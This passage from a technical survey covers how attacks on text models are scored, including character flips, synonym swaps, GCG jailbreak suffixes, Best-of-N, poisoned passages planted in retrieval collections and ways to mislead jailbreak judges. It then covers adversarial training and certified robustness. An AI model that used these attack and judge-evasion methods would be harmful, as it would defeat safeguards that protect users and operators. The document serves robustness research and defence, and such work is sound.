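$$\text{success}(c) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\left[\hat{y}_i \neq y_i \ \text{and} \ p(\hat{y}_i \mid x_i') \ge c\right],$$

where the bracket counts as 1 if both conditions hold and 0 otherwise. Ebrahimi and colleagues plotted HotFlip's success against this threshold. With the four classes in AG's News, a wrong answer can win with a probability of just over 25%, so even a threshold of 0.5 excludes some errors. A higher threshold is a fairer test if, for example, people review every answer the model is unsure about.

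The confidence threshold affects the attack as well as the scoring, because the search continues past the first wrong answer until the model is confident enough in a wrong answer. With a threshold of 0.5, HotFlip changed 4.18% of characters on average, which is probably more than it needed to cause an error at any confidence level.

### Edits, queries and computation

The usual measure of how much an attack changes is the average share of tokens changed,

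$$\frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{i \in S} \frac{\text{tokens changed in text } i}{\text{tokens in text } i},$$

where $S$ is the set of successful attacks. This can make a better attack look worse. Suppose attack A succeeds on 100 easy texts by changing 5% of the words. Attack B does the same on those texts and also succeeds on 100 harder ones by changing 15%. B's average is 10%, twice A's, although B did at least as well on every text. Comparing the two attacks only on texts that both of them broke would avoid this.

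Running times can also mislead when attacks succeed at different rates. On Rotten Tomatoes reviews, Herel and colleagues measured 0.51 seconds per sentence for TFAdjusted with the USE sentence encoder and 0.77 seconds with their own encoder. They point out that the USE version looks faster only because it almost never succeeds. Its success rate was 0.3%, compared with 12.6% with their encoder. Dividing the time per sentence by the success rate gives nearly three minutes per success with USE and about six seconds with their encoder.

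The number of model queries, meaning how many texts the attacker runs the model on, doesn't depend on hardware. This measure suits black-box attacks, which often have a query limit. But it leaves out backward passes, so it understates the computation gradient attacks use. Ben-Tov and Sharif therefore gave every optimiser in their comparison the same number of arithmetic operations.

The time an attack takes depends heavily on the program used to run it. Ben-Tov and Sharif compared their version of GCG with nanoGCG, a popular existing one, using identical settings and 500 steps each. The two reached similar average losses (0.597 and 0.633), but the new version took about 60 minutes and nanoGCG about 149. A small change to the calculation can save even more time. In *Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval*, Li, Eustratiadis and Kanoulas (2025) cut the time to generate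 one poisoned passage from four hours to 15 minutes on the same hardware, mainly by averaging the query vectors in advance instead of computing a gradient for every query.

### Counting only the successes that people accept

The valid success rate is the attack success rate multiplied by the share of successful attacks that people accept as valid. Having people check every success is expensive, so researchers usually have them check a sample.

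Herel and colleagues call their version the "real" attack success rate. For each attack and dataset, they took up to 100 successful examples and had five annotators, all native or highly proficient English speakers, compare them with the originals. A success counted as real if its average rating was at least 2.5 out of 4, the standard described earlier. The table gives the raw and real rates, in per cent, for TextFooler with each sentence encoder.

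| Texts | USE, raw | USE, real | New encoder, raw | New encoder, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive tweets | 75.4 | 20.4 | 68.3 | 30.7 |
| Hate-speech tweets | 69.1 | 27.0 | 65.6 | 45.9 |
| Rotten Tomatoes | 96.4 | 41.5 | 89.0 | 61.4 |
| Yelp reviews | 90.5 | 7.2 | 87.4 | 36.7 |

On all four datasets, USE has the higher raw success rate but the new encoder has the higher real success rate, so choosing between them by raw success would favor the wrong one.

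The real rates are less precise than they look. The 7.2% for Yelp corresponds to eight accepted examples out of 100, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 4% to 14% for the real rate, still well below 36.7%. In the worked case above, if people had judged a random 100 of the 630 successes and accepted 40, the valid success rate would be between about 22% and 35%.

The result also depends on what the annotators are asked. A change that keeps a text's meaning usually keeps its correct label too, but Morris and colleagues describe a task where it doesn't. If a classifier must tell modern English from Early Modern English, changing "why" to "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the correct label. For a classifier, it is therefore more relevant to ask annotators whether the original label is still correct.

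An attacker may also need the altered text to be grammatical. Morris and colleagues give the example of someone trying to get a plagiarised paper past a plagiarism checker. Grammatical errors are acceptable in a pirated document, because the people who download it know it has been altered and don't mind. A grammar checker found more errors after the attack than before in 50% of TextFooler's examples and 32% of GeneticAttack's, so a large share of these successes would fail for the plagiarised paper but work for the pirated document.

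### Lenient rules can look like a better search

TextFooler's published success rate was higher than GeneticAttack's, which made TextFooler's search look better. Morris and colleagues ran both searches against BERT on 1,000 Rotten Tomatoes reviews under the same rules, first TextFooler's own and then the stricter TFAdjusted rules. They traced the difference in published success rates to TextFooler's looser rules.

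| Rules | Search | Success | Words changed | Queries per attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | TextFooler | 91.1% | 18.9% | 77.0 |
| TextFooler | GeneticAttack | 95.0% | 17.2% | 3,225.7 |
| TFAdjusted | TextFooler | 10.6% | 11.1% | 27.1 |
| TFAdjusted | GeneticAttack | 12.0% | 11.0% | 4,431.6 |

Under TextFooler's rules, GeneticAttack's search succeeded more often and changed slightly fewer words, but it needed over 40 times as many queries. Under the stricter rules, it needed over 160 times as many, and its lead of 1.4 percentage points could be due to chance, given a sample of about 1,000 inputs. Changing the rules moved the success rate by more than 80 percentage points, compared with at most four for changing the search.

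Which search is better depends on how easily the attacker can query the model. An attacker with a copy of the model might well accept 3,000 queries for four more successes per hundred texts, but one who has to submit each text to somebody else's service probably wouldn't.

Even GeneticAttack's 3.9-point lead means little outside this controlled comparison. Morris and colleagues report 86.6% for TextFooler on the same dataset in their main results, which is 4.5 points below the 91.1% in this comparison.

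### Translation

A sentence has no single correct translation, so an attack can damage the output to varying degrees. If the attacker changed the meaning of the input, a large change in the output is not evidence of an error. Michel and colleagues therefore require an adversarial example to preserve the meaning of the source text and destroy it in the translation.

Let $x$ be the original sentence and $\hat{x}$ the altered one, $y$ a human reference translation, and $y_M$ and $\hat{y}_M$ the model's translations before and after the attack. With a similarity score $s$ between 0 and 1, the relative damage to the translation is

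$$d_{\text{tgt}} = \max\left(0,\ \frac{s(y, y_M) - s(y, \hat{y}_M)}{s(y, y_M)}\right).$$

Dividing by the original score makes languages easier to compare. A fall from 0.60 to 0.45 and a fall from 0.40 to 0.30 both count as 25% damage. The success score adds the similarity of the two source sentences:

$$\mathcal{S} = s(x, \hat{x}) + d_{\text{tgt}}.$$

The attack succeeds if $\mathcal{S}$ is above 1, which means that the translation lost a larger share of its score than the source did.

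The table applies this to one of Michel and colleagues' French-to-English models, a recurrent network that reads whole words. Each attack replaced three words per sentence.

| Allowed replacements | Source similarity | Damage to translation | $\mathcal{S}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any word | 0.743 | 0.256 | 0.999 |
| Ten nearest neighbours in the embedding table | 0.776 | 0.152 | 0.928 |
| Misspellings made by swapping letters | 0.866 | 0.236 | 1.102 |

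The unrestricted attack did the most damage to the translation but fell just short of success because it damaged the source about as much. Swapping letters did slightly less damage to the translation and much less to the source. It was the only kind of attack whose total score consistently averaged above 1 across the models and languages that Michel and colleagues tested. They recommend reporting both parts of the score and using the sum only when a single number is necessary.

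They calculated these similarities with chrF, which compares the short runs of characters that two texts share. To choose a measure, they had people rate 900 pairs of French sentences and 1,200 pairs of English ones from 0 (completely different meaning) to 5 (equivalent and well formed). Two people rated each pair, and a third decided if they disagreed. Correlations with these ratings were as follows:

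| Measure | French | English |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.415 | 0.357 |
| METEOR | 0.440 | 0.478 |
| chrF | 0.586 | 0.497 |

BLEU counts matching words and phrases, so a misspelt word counts as completely wrong. METEOR also matches synonyms and word forms, which requires separate resources for each language. chrF was significantly better than METEOR in French but not in English, where METEOR has better resources.

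This supports chrF over BLEU, but a correlation of 0.586 leaves about two-thirds of the variation in people's ratings unexplained. In one example, letter swaps in a French sentence meaning "It was in July 1969" changed the model's translation from "This was in July 1969" to "This is. in 1969." The translation lost the month, yet chrF recorded no damage. Character overlap is also a poor guide for word swaps, since "expensive" and "inexpensive" share most of their letters.

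### Document search

For attacks on document search, the denominator is the number of test queries. If the attacker plants a set of passages $A$ in a collection $\mathcal{C}$, top-$k$ success is

$$\text{success at } k = \frac{1}{n_q} \sum_{i=1}^{n_q} \mathbb{1}\left[\text{top } k \text{ results for } q_i \text{ include a passage from } A\right].$$

The rate increases with $k$ and with the number of planted passages, and it falls as the collection grows. Suppose 0.1% of genuine passages match a typical query better than the planted one does. In a collection of 10,000, about ten passages rank above the planted one, so it appears in the top 20. In a collection of 2.7 million, about 2,700 rank above it, which puts it far outside the top 20.

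Su and colleagues used random samples of 10,000 passages to make their datasets comparable. Li and colleagues list 2,681,468 passages for the Natural Questions collection in their reproduction of a 2023 attack by Zhong and colleagues. Both studies planted one passage, counted the top 20 results, and used the random-position version of HotFlip.

| Retriever | 10,000 passages | 2.7 million passages |
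|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 91.1% | 80.1% |
| Contriever-MS | 58.4% | 48.4% |
| ANCE | 65.7% | 1.0% |
| DPR-mul | 5.4% | 0.0% |
| DPR-nq | 2.0% | 0.0% |

Li and colleagues used longer passages (50 tokens instead of 30) and up to 5,000 steps instead of 2,000, both of which should help the attacker. The larger collection is therefore the most likely reason attack success collapsed on ANCE. The effect varies too much between retrievers for a simple correction to convert one column into the other.

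During training, Su and colleagues also counted how often the planted passage matched a query better than the correct passage did. This measure doesn't depend on collection size because it compares only two passages per query. But an operator can't use it to tell how often users would see the planted passage.

Success rates with a single passage can vary widely between runs. Li and colleagues' faster method averaged 44.6% with one passage against Contriever-MS over five random seeds, with a standard deviation of 21.2 points, so one run could easily have come out at 25% or 65%. With 50 passages, the average was 95.4% and the standard deviation 2.4 points. Zhong and colleagues had originally reported 0.5% for one passage against the same retriever, but Li and colleagues got 48.4% using Zhong and colleagues' code and suspect a typing error in the original table.

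### Generated answers

When a model writes free text, researchers score the attack by exact match, by keyword or by grading the answer.

Exact match requires the output to equal a string that the attacker chose in advance, as in the question-answering attack that aimed for "new york". It is easy to check and requires no judgement, but it counts "New York City" as a failure. With chat models, attackers often check only whether the reply begins by agreeing, but the model may still refuse in the next sentence. The optimisation loss has a related weakness, because the search computes it with the target answer already filled in. Ben-Tov and Sharif therefore also measured the BLEU overlap between the target and the model's actual output, which gives partial credit for a near match.

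Keyword matching checks that the output contains a required word, such as "psychopath" in a translation, or that it contains no refusal phrases. The refusal check counts a nonsensical answer as a success if it has no refusal phrase, and counts an answer as a failure if it apologises and then does what the attacker asked.

A person or another model can instead grade the whole answer, which in principle avoids these errors. People are expensive, so the grader is usually a model, called a judge. The measured success rate then depends on the judge. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compares automated judges with human majority votes on 596 answers. For a classifier trained for the task, people agreed with 83.5% of the successes it reported (its precision), and it found 97.4% of the successes that people identified (its recall). Three general chat models had precisions between 81%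 and 94%, but recalls between 6% and 65%.

These differences are large enough to reverse a conclusion. A judge's reported rate multiplied by its precision equals the true rate multiplied by its recall, so

$$\text{true rate} = \text{reported rate} \times \frac{\text{precision}}{\text{recall}}.$$

If the true attack success rate were 50%, the trained classifier would give a rate of about 58%. Chat models with a precision of 0.9 would give 36% at a recall of 0.65 and 3% at a recall of 0.06.

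*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) is a larger study based on 6,642 human labels of answers from four models under several attacks. One automated judge, StrongREJECT, had marked all of the answers as harmful, but people agreed on only 1,437, or 22%. (The paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless answers, but its counts are consistent with its description of the scores.) On a balanced subset, four other judges did only slightly better than chance on average.

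That test was harder than ordinary use. One judge had already wrongly flagged every harmless answer in it, so other judges were more likely than usual to flag those answers too. This probably explains much of the contrast with the trained classifier's good results on the 596 answers. But researchers report an attack as successful only when their judge flags the answer, so wrongly flagged answers are the errors that inflate success rates.

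Judge errors inflate measured success rates most for attacks that try many answers. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers as harmful, an attack that generates 100 harmless answers and keeps the highest-scoring one has a 63% chance of at least one false success. Best-of-N, an attack that repeatedly makes random character changes to a request, can generate up to 10,000 answers. An attack that uses the judge's score to guide its search can also end up finding harmless answers that the judge misclassifies, instead of getting the victim model to produce harmful ones.

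*A Coin Flip for Safety* corrects reported rates by multiplying them by the judge's precision, much as valid success is calculated by multiplying the raw rate by the share of successes that people accept. This removes false successes but doesn't add back real successes the judge missed. With a recall of 0.06, the corrected rate would leave out 94% of the real successes.

Human graders also need a definition of "harmful." In this study, they counted an answer as harmful if the model went along with the request, even if the content was wrong or wouldn't work. The resulting rate measures how often the model complied, not how useful its answers would be to an attacker.

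### Whether a lower loss means more success

Comparing searches by their final loss avoids the need for a judge, but only makes sense if a lower loss leads to more success. Ben-Tov and Sharif found that it mostly does. Across their 14 optimisers, the rankings by loss and by judged success had a Spearman correlation of 0.90, so an optimiser's positions in the two rankings typically differed by a little under two places.

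The correlation is between averages for each optimiser, so it doesn't show that a particular trigger with a low loss will work. The judge was a version of StrongREJECT, which may produce more false successes for some optimisers than for others. All 14 optimisers also minimised the same loss for the same target answers.

Losses for different target texts are not on the same scale, so comparing attacks with different targets requires judging the model's answers. In a second experiment, Ben-Tov and Sharif kept the optimiser fixed and replaced the standard agreeable opening with text from a version of the model that no longer refused. They tested each trigger on 100 requests it had not been optimised for, and the new target raised the median success by more than half.

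### Comparing rates from different studies

HotFlip's 98.16% success rate on AG's News is not directly comparable to the 98.51% that Abad Rocamora and colleagues reported for Charmer on the same dataset, because the two attacks had different victim models, edit budgets and search methods. The rates therefore don't establish whether BERT, which Charmer attacked, is as fragile as the older character model that HotFlip attacked.

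In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) set out two conditions for comparing attack success rates. The rates must estimate quantities worth comparing, and the measurements must be valid estimates of those quantities. They developed these conditions for attacks on chat models, but both apply equally well to classifiers.

Their main example of the first condition is a study that reported 89% success for a method called Generation Exploitation and 31% for GCG. For GCG, the researchers generated one answer per request, using the final suffix. For their own method, they generated 392 answers under different sampling settings and used a scoring model to pick the best one. If a request has a chance $p$ of succeeding each time, its chance of succeeding at least once in $K$ attempts is

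$$1 - (1 - p)^K.$$

With $p = 0.01$ and $K = 392$, this is 98%. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a fairer test would also have given GCG 392 attempts, using suffixes from different steps of its search.

In one test of repetition alone, researchers sent 160 unaltered requests to Llama 2-7B Chat, an older model, 50 times each at a high randomness setting. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer counted as a success. In an earlier comparison of 17 attack methods on the same requests, the best method reached 88% on this model and most stayed below 60%, although the judges were not identical. An attack that takes the best of many attempts should therefore have to beat plain repetition with the same number of attempts.

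The second condition can fail even when both studies use the same judge. If the judge flags a share TPR of true successes and a share FPR of failures, and the true success rate is $\alpha$, the expected reported rate is

$$\text{TPR} \cdot \alpha + \text{FPR} \cdot (1 - \alpha).$$

Suppose an attack's true success rate is 50% on each of two models. The judge flags 76% of true successes and 16% of failures in the first model's answers, and 90% and 30% in the second's. It is right 80% of the time for both models, but it reports a success rate of 46% for the first and 60% for the second. Because overall accuracy doesn't reveal this difference, researchers need to measure the judge's errors separately for each model and each attack they compare.

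The test inputs can also be invalid. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten of those 160 requests, which were supposed to violate OpenAI's rules on political activity. They judged only one to be a clear violation, seven borderline and two harmless. Answering a harmless request is not a failure, so counting it as a successful attack inflates the success rate even when no attack is used. Text classifiers have the same problem when the dataset's label is wrong.

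### What a report should state

A reader can interpret a success rate only if the report gives:

- the victim model, its accuracy before the attack, and the number of inputs in the denominator
- the goal, including any target answer or required confidence
- the edit budget and every substitution constraint, with the threshold and the encoder or word vectors behind it
- the attacker's access to the model, and the average queries or computation per input, including failed attempts
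- the number of attempts per input, and whether one success among them is enough
- the number of random seeds and the spread between them
- for document search, the value of $k$, the number of planted passages and the size of the collection
- the share of a random sample of successes that people accept, with the sample size and the exact question they answered
- for an automated judge, its precision and recall on human-labelled answers from the same models and attacks

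*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* also recommends attacking the judge itself. Adding harmless framing around a harmful answer, without changing the answer, reversed the chat-model judges' verdicts 57% to 100% of the time.

Publishing the result of every attempt on every input would help most. Chouldechova and colleagues found that papers often define their success rates ambiguously and leave the calculation out of the code they release. With the full results, a reader can recompute the rate with a different denominator or number of attempts, or have people recheck the successes.

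## Training and certifying models against substitutions

The standard defence against token substitution is adversarial training, which adds attacked texts to the training data with their original labels. The model changes after every batch, so the attack has to run repeatedly on the latest version, and HotFlip is fast enough for this.

Ebrahimi and colleagues flipped 20% of the characters in each training text, a share they set using held-out data. They chose all the flips using a single backward pass and added the altered texts to the batch. Then they attacked the trained news classifier with the slower beam search, using only flips. For comparison, they trained one classifier on random character edits and another on adversarial noise added to the character embeddings.

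| Training | Error on clean text | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 8.27% | 98.16% |
| Random character edits | 8.60% | 95.63% |
| Noise on embeddings | 8.03% | 87.43% |
| HotFlip | 7.65% | 69.32% |

If the success rates cover only items that the classifier got right before the attack, HotFlip training raised after-attack accuracy from about 2% to 28%. Training on random edits barely helped, probably because most flips do little damage and few training examples contained a harmful one. Training with embedding noise helped more, but it used points that correspond to no character. The improvement in clean error amounts to 47 of 7,600 items, so it might not appear in a repeat run.

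The attack still succeeded on 69% of items. Ebrahimi and colleagues put this down mainly to the training attack being weaker than beam search.

### Adding synonym swaps to the training data

Morris and colleagues found that adding examples from either of two synonym attacks to BERT's training data did not significantly change its robustness. They attacked 9,595 film reviews from a training set with TextFooler, which produced 7,382 successful examples, and with TFAdjusted, their stricter version, which produced 825. They added each set of examples to a separate copy of the training set, trained BERT on each copy with five random seeds, and attacked the new models using 1,000 test reviews. TextFooler's examples slightly lowered accuracy on ordinary reviews, perhaps because many of its swaps change a review's meaning and leave the label wrong.

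Alzantot and colleagues had also found no benefit from this kind of training, but Jin and colleagues had reported a gain. Morris and colleagues used five seeds, which gives better evidence than one, and saw robustness vary a lot between seeds and even between stages of the same training run. They guess that Jin and colleagues may have trained one model on each dataset and happened to see an improvement.

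The result is compatible with HotFlip's. Morris and colleagues generated their examples once, by attacking the original model, so the new model could learn those examples and still fail on others. HotFlip generated its examples during training, by attacking the current model at every step.

### Adversarial training of language models

Searching for new token swaps at every step takes a lot of computation for large models. In *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026) describe the usual shortcut of perturbing the embeddings along the gradient. Their own method gives extra weight to the examples that are hardest for the model.

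*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* compared this shortcut with real flips on a reward model built on Llama 3.2 3B. A reward model scores a chat model's answers, and an attack succeeded if its edits made a worse answer outscore a better one. HotFlip training made one step of flips and penalised the model whenever the altered text scored higher than the original. The table gives attack success rates and, in the last column, accuracy on unaltered answers.

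| Training | HotFlip | Random typos and word edits | Swaps proposed by a language model | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 95.3% | 93.3% | 99.3% | 63.3% |
| Perturbed embeddings | 92.7% | 89.0% | 98.0% | 63.3% |
| Random edits | 88.0% | 67.0% | 96.0% | 63.0% |
| HotFlip | 68.3% | 73.7% | 97.0% | 63.2% |
| Combined | 64.7% | 62.7% | 97.0% | 62.9% |

As in 2018, training on real flips protected the model better than training on perturbed embeddings, and it barely reduced accuracy. Swaps proposed by a masked language model, which need no gradient from the attacked model, still succeeded 97% of the time, but HotFlip training raised the average number of steps they needed from 49 to 76.

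The protection also didn't extend to inserted text. In a document retriever, adding an irrelevant sentence to a relevant passage raised the passage's score 31.2% of the time before HotFlip training and 30.2% afterwards. Training on inserted sentences cut the rate to 10.2%.

Training against one attack can make another more effective. *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior* (2026) trained models to respond consistently when software splits the same text into different tokens. This also made them more robust to character noise, which they had not seen in training. But on two models, two of the three training objectives increased the success of BEAST, an attack that builds an adversarial suffix from the model's next-token predictions.

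### When a gradient attack fails for the wrong reason

A low success rate for HotFlip may mean that few damaging flips exist, or only that the gradient no longer points to them. The second can easily happen with the two-word film-review model from earlier. Suppose its owner multiplies the positive score $z$ by 100 before converting it to a probability. The model's answer to each review stays the same, because multiplying by 100 doesn't change the sign of $z$.

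For "good film", the score is now 200 and the slope of the loss is about $-10^{-87}$, which ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. Every flip therefore gets a first-order estimate of zero, so HotFlip cannot rank them. Replacing "good" with "dull" still makes the model classify the review as negative, as running it on the new text would show. An attacker with white-box access could also restore the original ranking by taking the gradient of the score instead of the loss.

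Athalye, Carlini and Wagner described this kind of failure in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018). Huang, Stanforth and colleagues cite that paper in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (2019) as a reason to distrust defences tested only with known attacks. They checked HotFlip's results by trying every permitted combination of edits. To make that feasible, they allowed only neighbouring-key typos, at most three per film-review sentence and two per news item. One sentence still had over 1.4 million altered versions.

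The table gives accuracy in per cent. The last row uses a method described in the next part of this section.

| Training | Reviews: clean | Reviews: HotFlip | Reviews: every combination | News: clean | News: HotFlip | News: every combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 79.8 | 36.5 | 10.3 | 89.5 | 75.4 | 65.1 |
| Random typos | 79.8 | 37.8 | 13.7 | 88.4 | 77.5 | 72.0 |
| HotFlip | 79.0 | 74.9 | 25.8 | 90.5 | 85.5 | 81.6 |
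| Interval bounds | 74.2 | 73.1 | 73.1 | 87.6 | 87.1 | 87.1 |

On film reviews, HotFlip training appeared to add 38 points of robustness, but the exhaustive search found a gain of only 15.5. In one sentence that HotFlip failed to break, changing "seen" to "sern" reversed the prediction. The experiment doesn't show whether HotFlip missed such edits because the gradients had become uninformative or because its search was too narrow. Either way, the 74.9% is a poor measure of the model's robustness. On news items, the real gain was 16.5 points, more than the 10 measured with HotFlip.

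Exhaustive search is rarely possible, but some checks that need less computation can reveal the problem. An attacker who has gradients can always ignore them, so a gradient attack that does worse than a gradient-free one under the same rules is a warning sign. Before HotFlip training, swaps proposed by a language model beat HotFlip on the reward model by 4 points, and afterward they beat it by almost 29. Random edits also became less effective after training, so part of the robustness was real.

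*Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) runs this kind of check, testing its models with both GCG and random suffixes. But its GCG attack stops after ten rounds of 128 candidates, about 0.5% of the forward passes in a typical GCG search, so a low success rate could also mean the search stopped too early.

### Proving that no allowed substitution works

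Certification avoids the problem by reasoning about all permitted substitutions at once. Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, used interval bound propagation, a method from computer vision. It starts with a list $S_i$ of the words allowed at each position $i$, including the original word, and finds the smallest box that contains all their embeddings. For each coordinate $j$, the box runs from

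$$\ell_{ij} = \min_{w \in S_i} e_{w,j} \quad \text{to} \quad u_{ij} = \max_{w \in S_i} e_{w,j}.$$

The method then computes the lowest and highest values that each unit in the next layer could take for any input in the boxes. For a layer with weights $W$ and constants $c$, these are

$$\ell' = W^{+}\ell + W^{-}u + c, \qquad u' = W^{+}u + W^{-}\ell + c,$$

where $W^{+}$ holds the positive weights and $W^{-}$ the negative ones. A positive weight gives its lowest output at the lowest input, and a negative weight at the highest. The calculation continues layer by layer to the output. If the lowest possible score for the correct class is above the highest possible score for every other class, no combination of listed words can change the answer.

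If, in the original film-review model, "fine" may replace "good" and nothing may replace "film", the first coordinate of the first word lies between 1 and 2. So does $z$, which makes the probability of a positive label at least 73% and certifies "good film". If "dull" may also replace "good", $z$ can fall to −1 and the certificate fails, as it should, because the model classifies "dull film" as negative.

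Certification can also fail when the model is robust. Suppose two interchangeable words have embeddings (2, 0) and (0, 2), and a model answers "positive" when the coordinates add up to more than 1. Both words give 2. But the box around them also contains (0, 0), which corresponds to neither word and gives 0, so the method can't certify the answer.

The bounds for ordinary networks are so loose that the method certifies almost nothing. Jia and colleagues therefore trained networks to minimise a weighted sum of the normal loss and the highest loss the bounds allow. They started with boxes that were single points and gradually enlarged them. They tested a convolutional network on 1,000 IMDB reviews, comparing certified accuracy with accuracy under the genetic search from GeneticAttack.

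| Training | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 7.9% | 0.1% |
| Random substitutions added | 35.2% | 0.3% |
| Interval bounds | 75.0% | 74.2% |

The true robust accuracy lies between the two columns, because the attack can miss substitutions that cause errors, and the bounds can fail to certify reviews that the model classifies correctly under every allowed substitution. The columns are within a point of each other for the network in the last row, but for the one in the middle row, the true figure could be anywhere from 0.3% to 35.2%. Certifying 1,000 reviews took five seconds, while attacking them took over three hours.

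The method lowered accuracy on unaltered reviews from 89% to 81%. It also works less well on deeper networks, because the bounds widen at every layer. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) tried it on BERT and found the bounds too loose to use.

### What a certificate covers

These certificates cover only the substitutions on the list. Jia and colleagues based their list on the counter-fitted neighbours that GeneticAttack allows, so their guarantee doesn't cover typos, inserted words or synonyms missing from it. The guarantee also covers some words that it shouldn't, since Chiang and Lee later found that most counter-fitted neighbours aren't true synonyms.

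Giving all similar words the same embedding would make swaps between them have no effect, but it would also merge words with opposite meanings. Jia and colleagues grouped every word with its neighbours, those neighbours with their own neighbours, and so on. Of 50,000 words, 19,122 ended up in a single group that included "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

Character edits need a different shape from a box. If any character may appear at any position, the box contains every text of that length, even when the attacker may change only two or three characters. Huang and colleagues instead started with the versions of a text that differ by one edit. If $x_0$ is the embedded original and $p_m$ is one of these versions, they moved each version $\delta$ times as far from the original:

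$$x_0 + \delta\,(p_m - x_0).$$

A text with $\delta$ edits is the average of the $\delta$ stretched points for its individual edits. The region spanned by the original and the stretched points therefore contains every text with up to $\delta$ edits. It also contains many points that match no text, but far fewer than the box does.

### Certificates for edit distance

Both of these methods handle only replacements. Abad Rocamora and colleagues removed this restriction in their 2025 certificate by calculating the most that a single character edit could change the model's scores. If the correct class leads another by a margin $g$, and one edit can change that margin by at most $G$, the lead survives at least

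$$\left\lfloor \frac{g}{G} \right\rfloor$$

edits, where the brackets mean rounding down. With $G = 1$, a lead of 2.7 certifies two edits.

On AG's News, their most accurate model classified 74.80% of items correctly. It was certified robust to any one edit on 38.80% of items and to any two edits on 13.93%. Testing every possible one-edit change showed that the model was robust on 62.07% of items, so the certificate missed more than a third of the robust items. Certification took about 0.01 seconds per item, compared with 29 seconds for testing every edit.

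Training that keeps $G$ at 1 or below can greatly reduce accuracy. On film-review sentences, a one-layer network scored 87.2% with ordinary training and 66.6% with this training. Always giving the more common answer would score 55.7%. The method works only for convolutional networks, not for the transformers used in current language models.

*AdaptDel* can certify a transformer because it treats the model as a black box. It deletes most of the words at random, classifies what remains, repeats this thousands of times and takes the most common answer. Suppose each word has a 90% chance of deletion. If an attacker replaces one word, the replacement is deleted from 90% of the samples, so it can affect at most 10% of the answers. Replacing five words can affect at most $1 - 0.9^5$, or 41%, of them.

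If there are two classes and the correct one gets 95% of the votes, it would still have at least 54% after five replacements, so the answer can't change. Six replacements could bring it below half. *CERT-ED* (2024), which introduced the fixed-deletion-rate version for text, shows that replacements are the worst case, so the same limit covers insertions and deletions. Because the vote shares come from random samples, the certificate holds only with a stated confidence, here 95%.

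*AdaptDel* deletes a larger share of longer texts, which can usually spare more words. A second version, AdaptDel+, tunes the amount for each range of lengths. The table gives results for RoBERTa, with misclassified texts counted as zero certified edits. (One of the paper's tables mislabels two datasets, so the labels here follow another table with the same figures.)

| Dataset | Average words | Normal accuracy | AdaptDel: accuracy | AdaptDel: certified word edits | AdaptDel+: accuracy | AdaptDel+: certified word edits |
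|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp, five ratings | 134 | 69.25% | 56.98% | 0.99 | 56.22% | 0.77 |
| IMDB | 231 | 93.48% | 87.99% | 2.86 | 88.06% | 2.77 |
| Spam emails | 228 | 98.02% | 97.73% | 6.25 | 96.93% | 12.35 |
| Unreliable news | 270 | 99.16% | 97.88% | 5.65 | 95.09% | 10.69 |

Word attacks are often allowed to change 10% of the words in a text, which is 23 words in an average IMDB review, so a certificate for about three words doesn't cover most of the changes allowed. Deleting more words extends the certificate but lowers accuracy. When the minimum deletion rate on IMDB rose from 50% to 95%, the average certificate grew from 0.34 edits to 4.26, while accuracy fell from 94.64% to 85.25%. Each certificate also requires 5,000 runs of the model, which take about two to four seconds per text on a data-centre GPU.

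Edit distance ignores meaning, even with better bounds. A certificate for one word edit on "a good film" covers the change to "a bad film", so a classifier with that certificate must misclassify one of the two. On short reviews, a certificate can therefore indicate a mistake. A long spam email usually contains many clues that it is spam, so changing a dozen words seldom alters the correct label, which may be why the spam certificates are so much larger.
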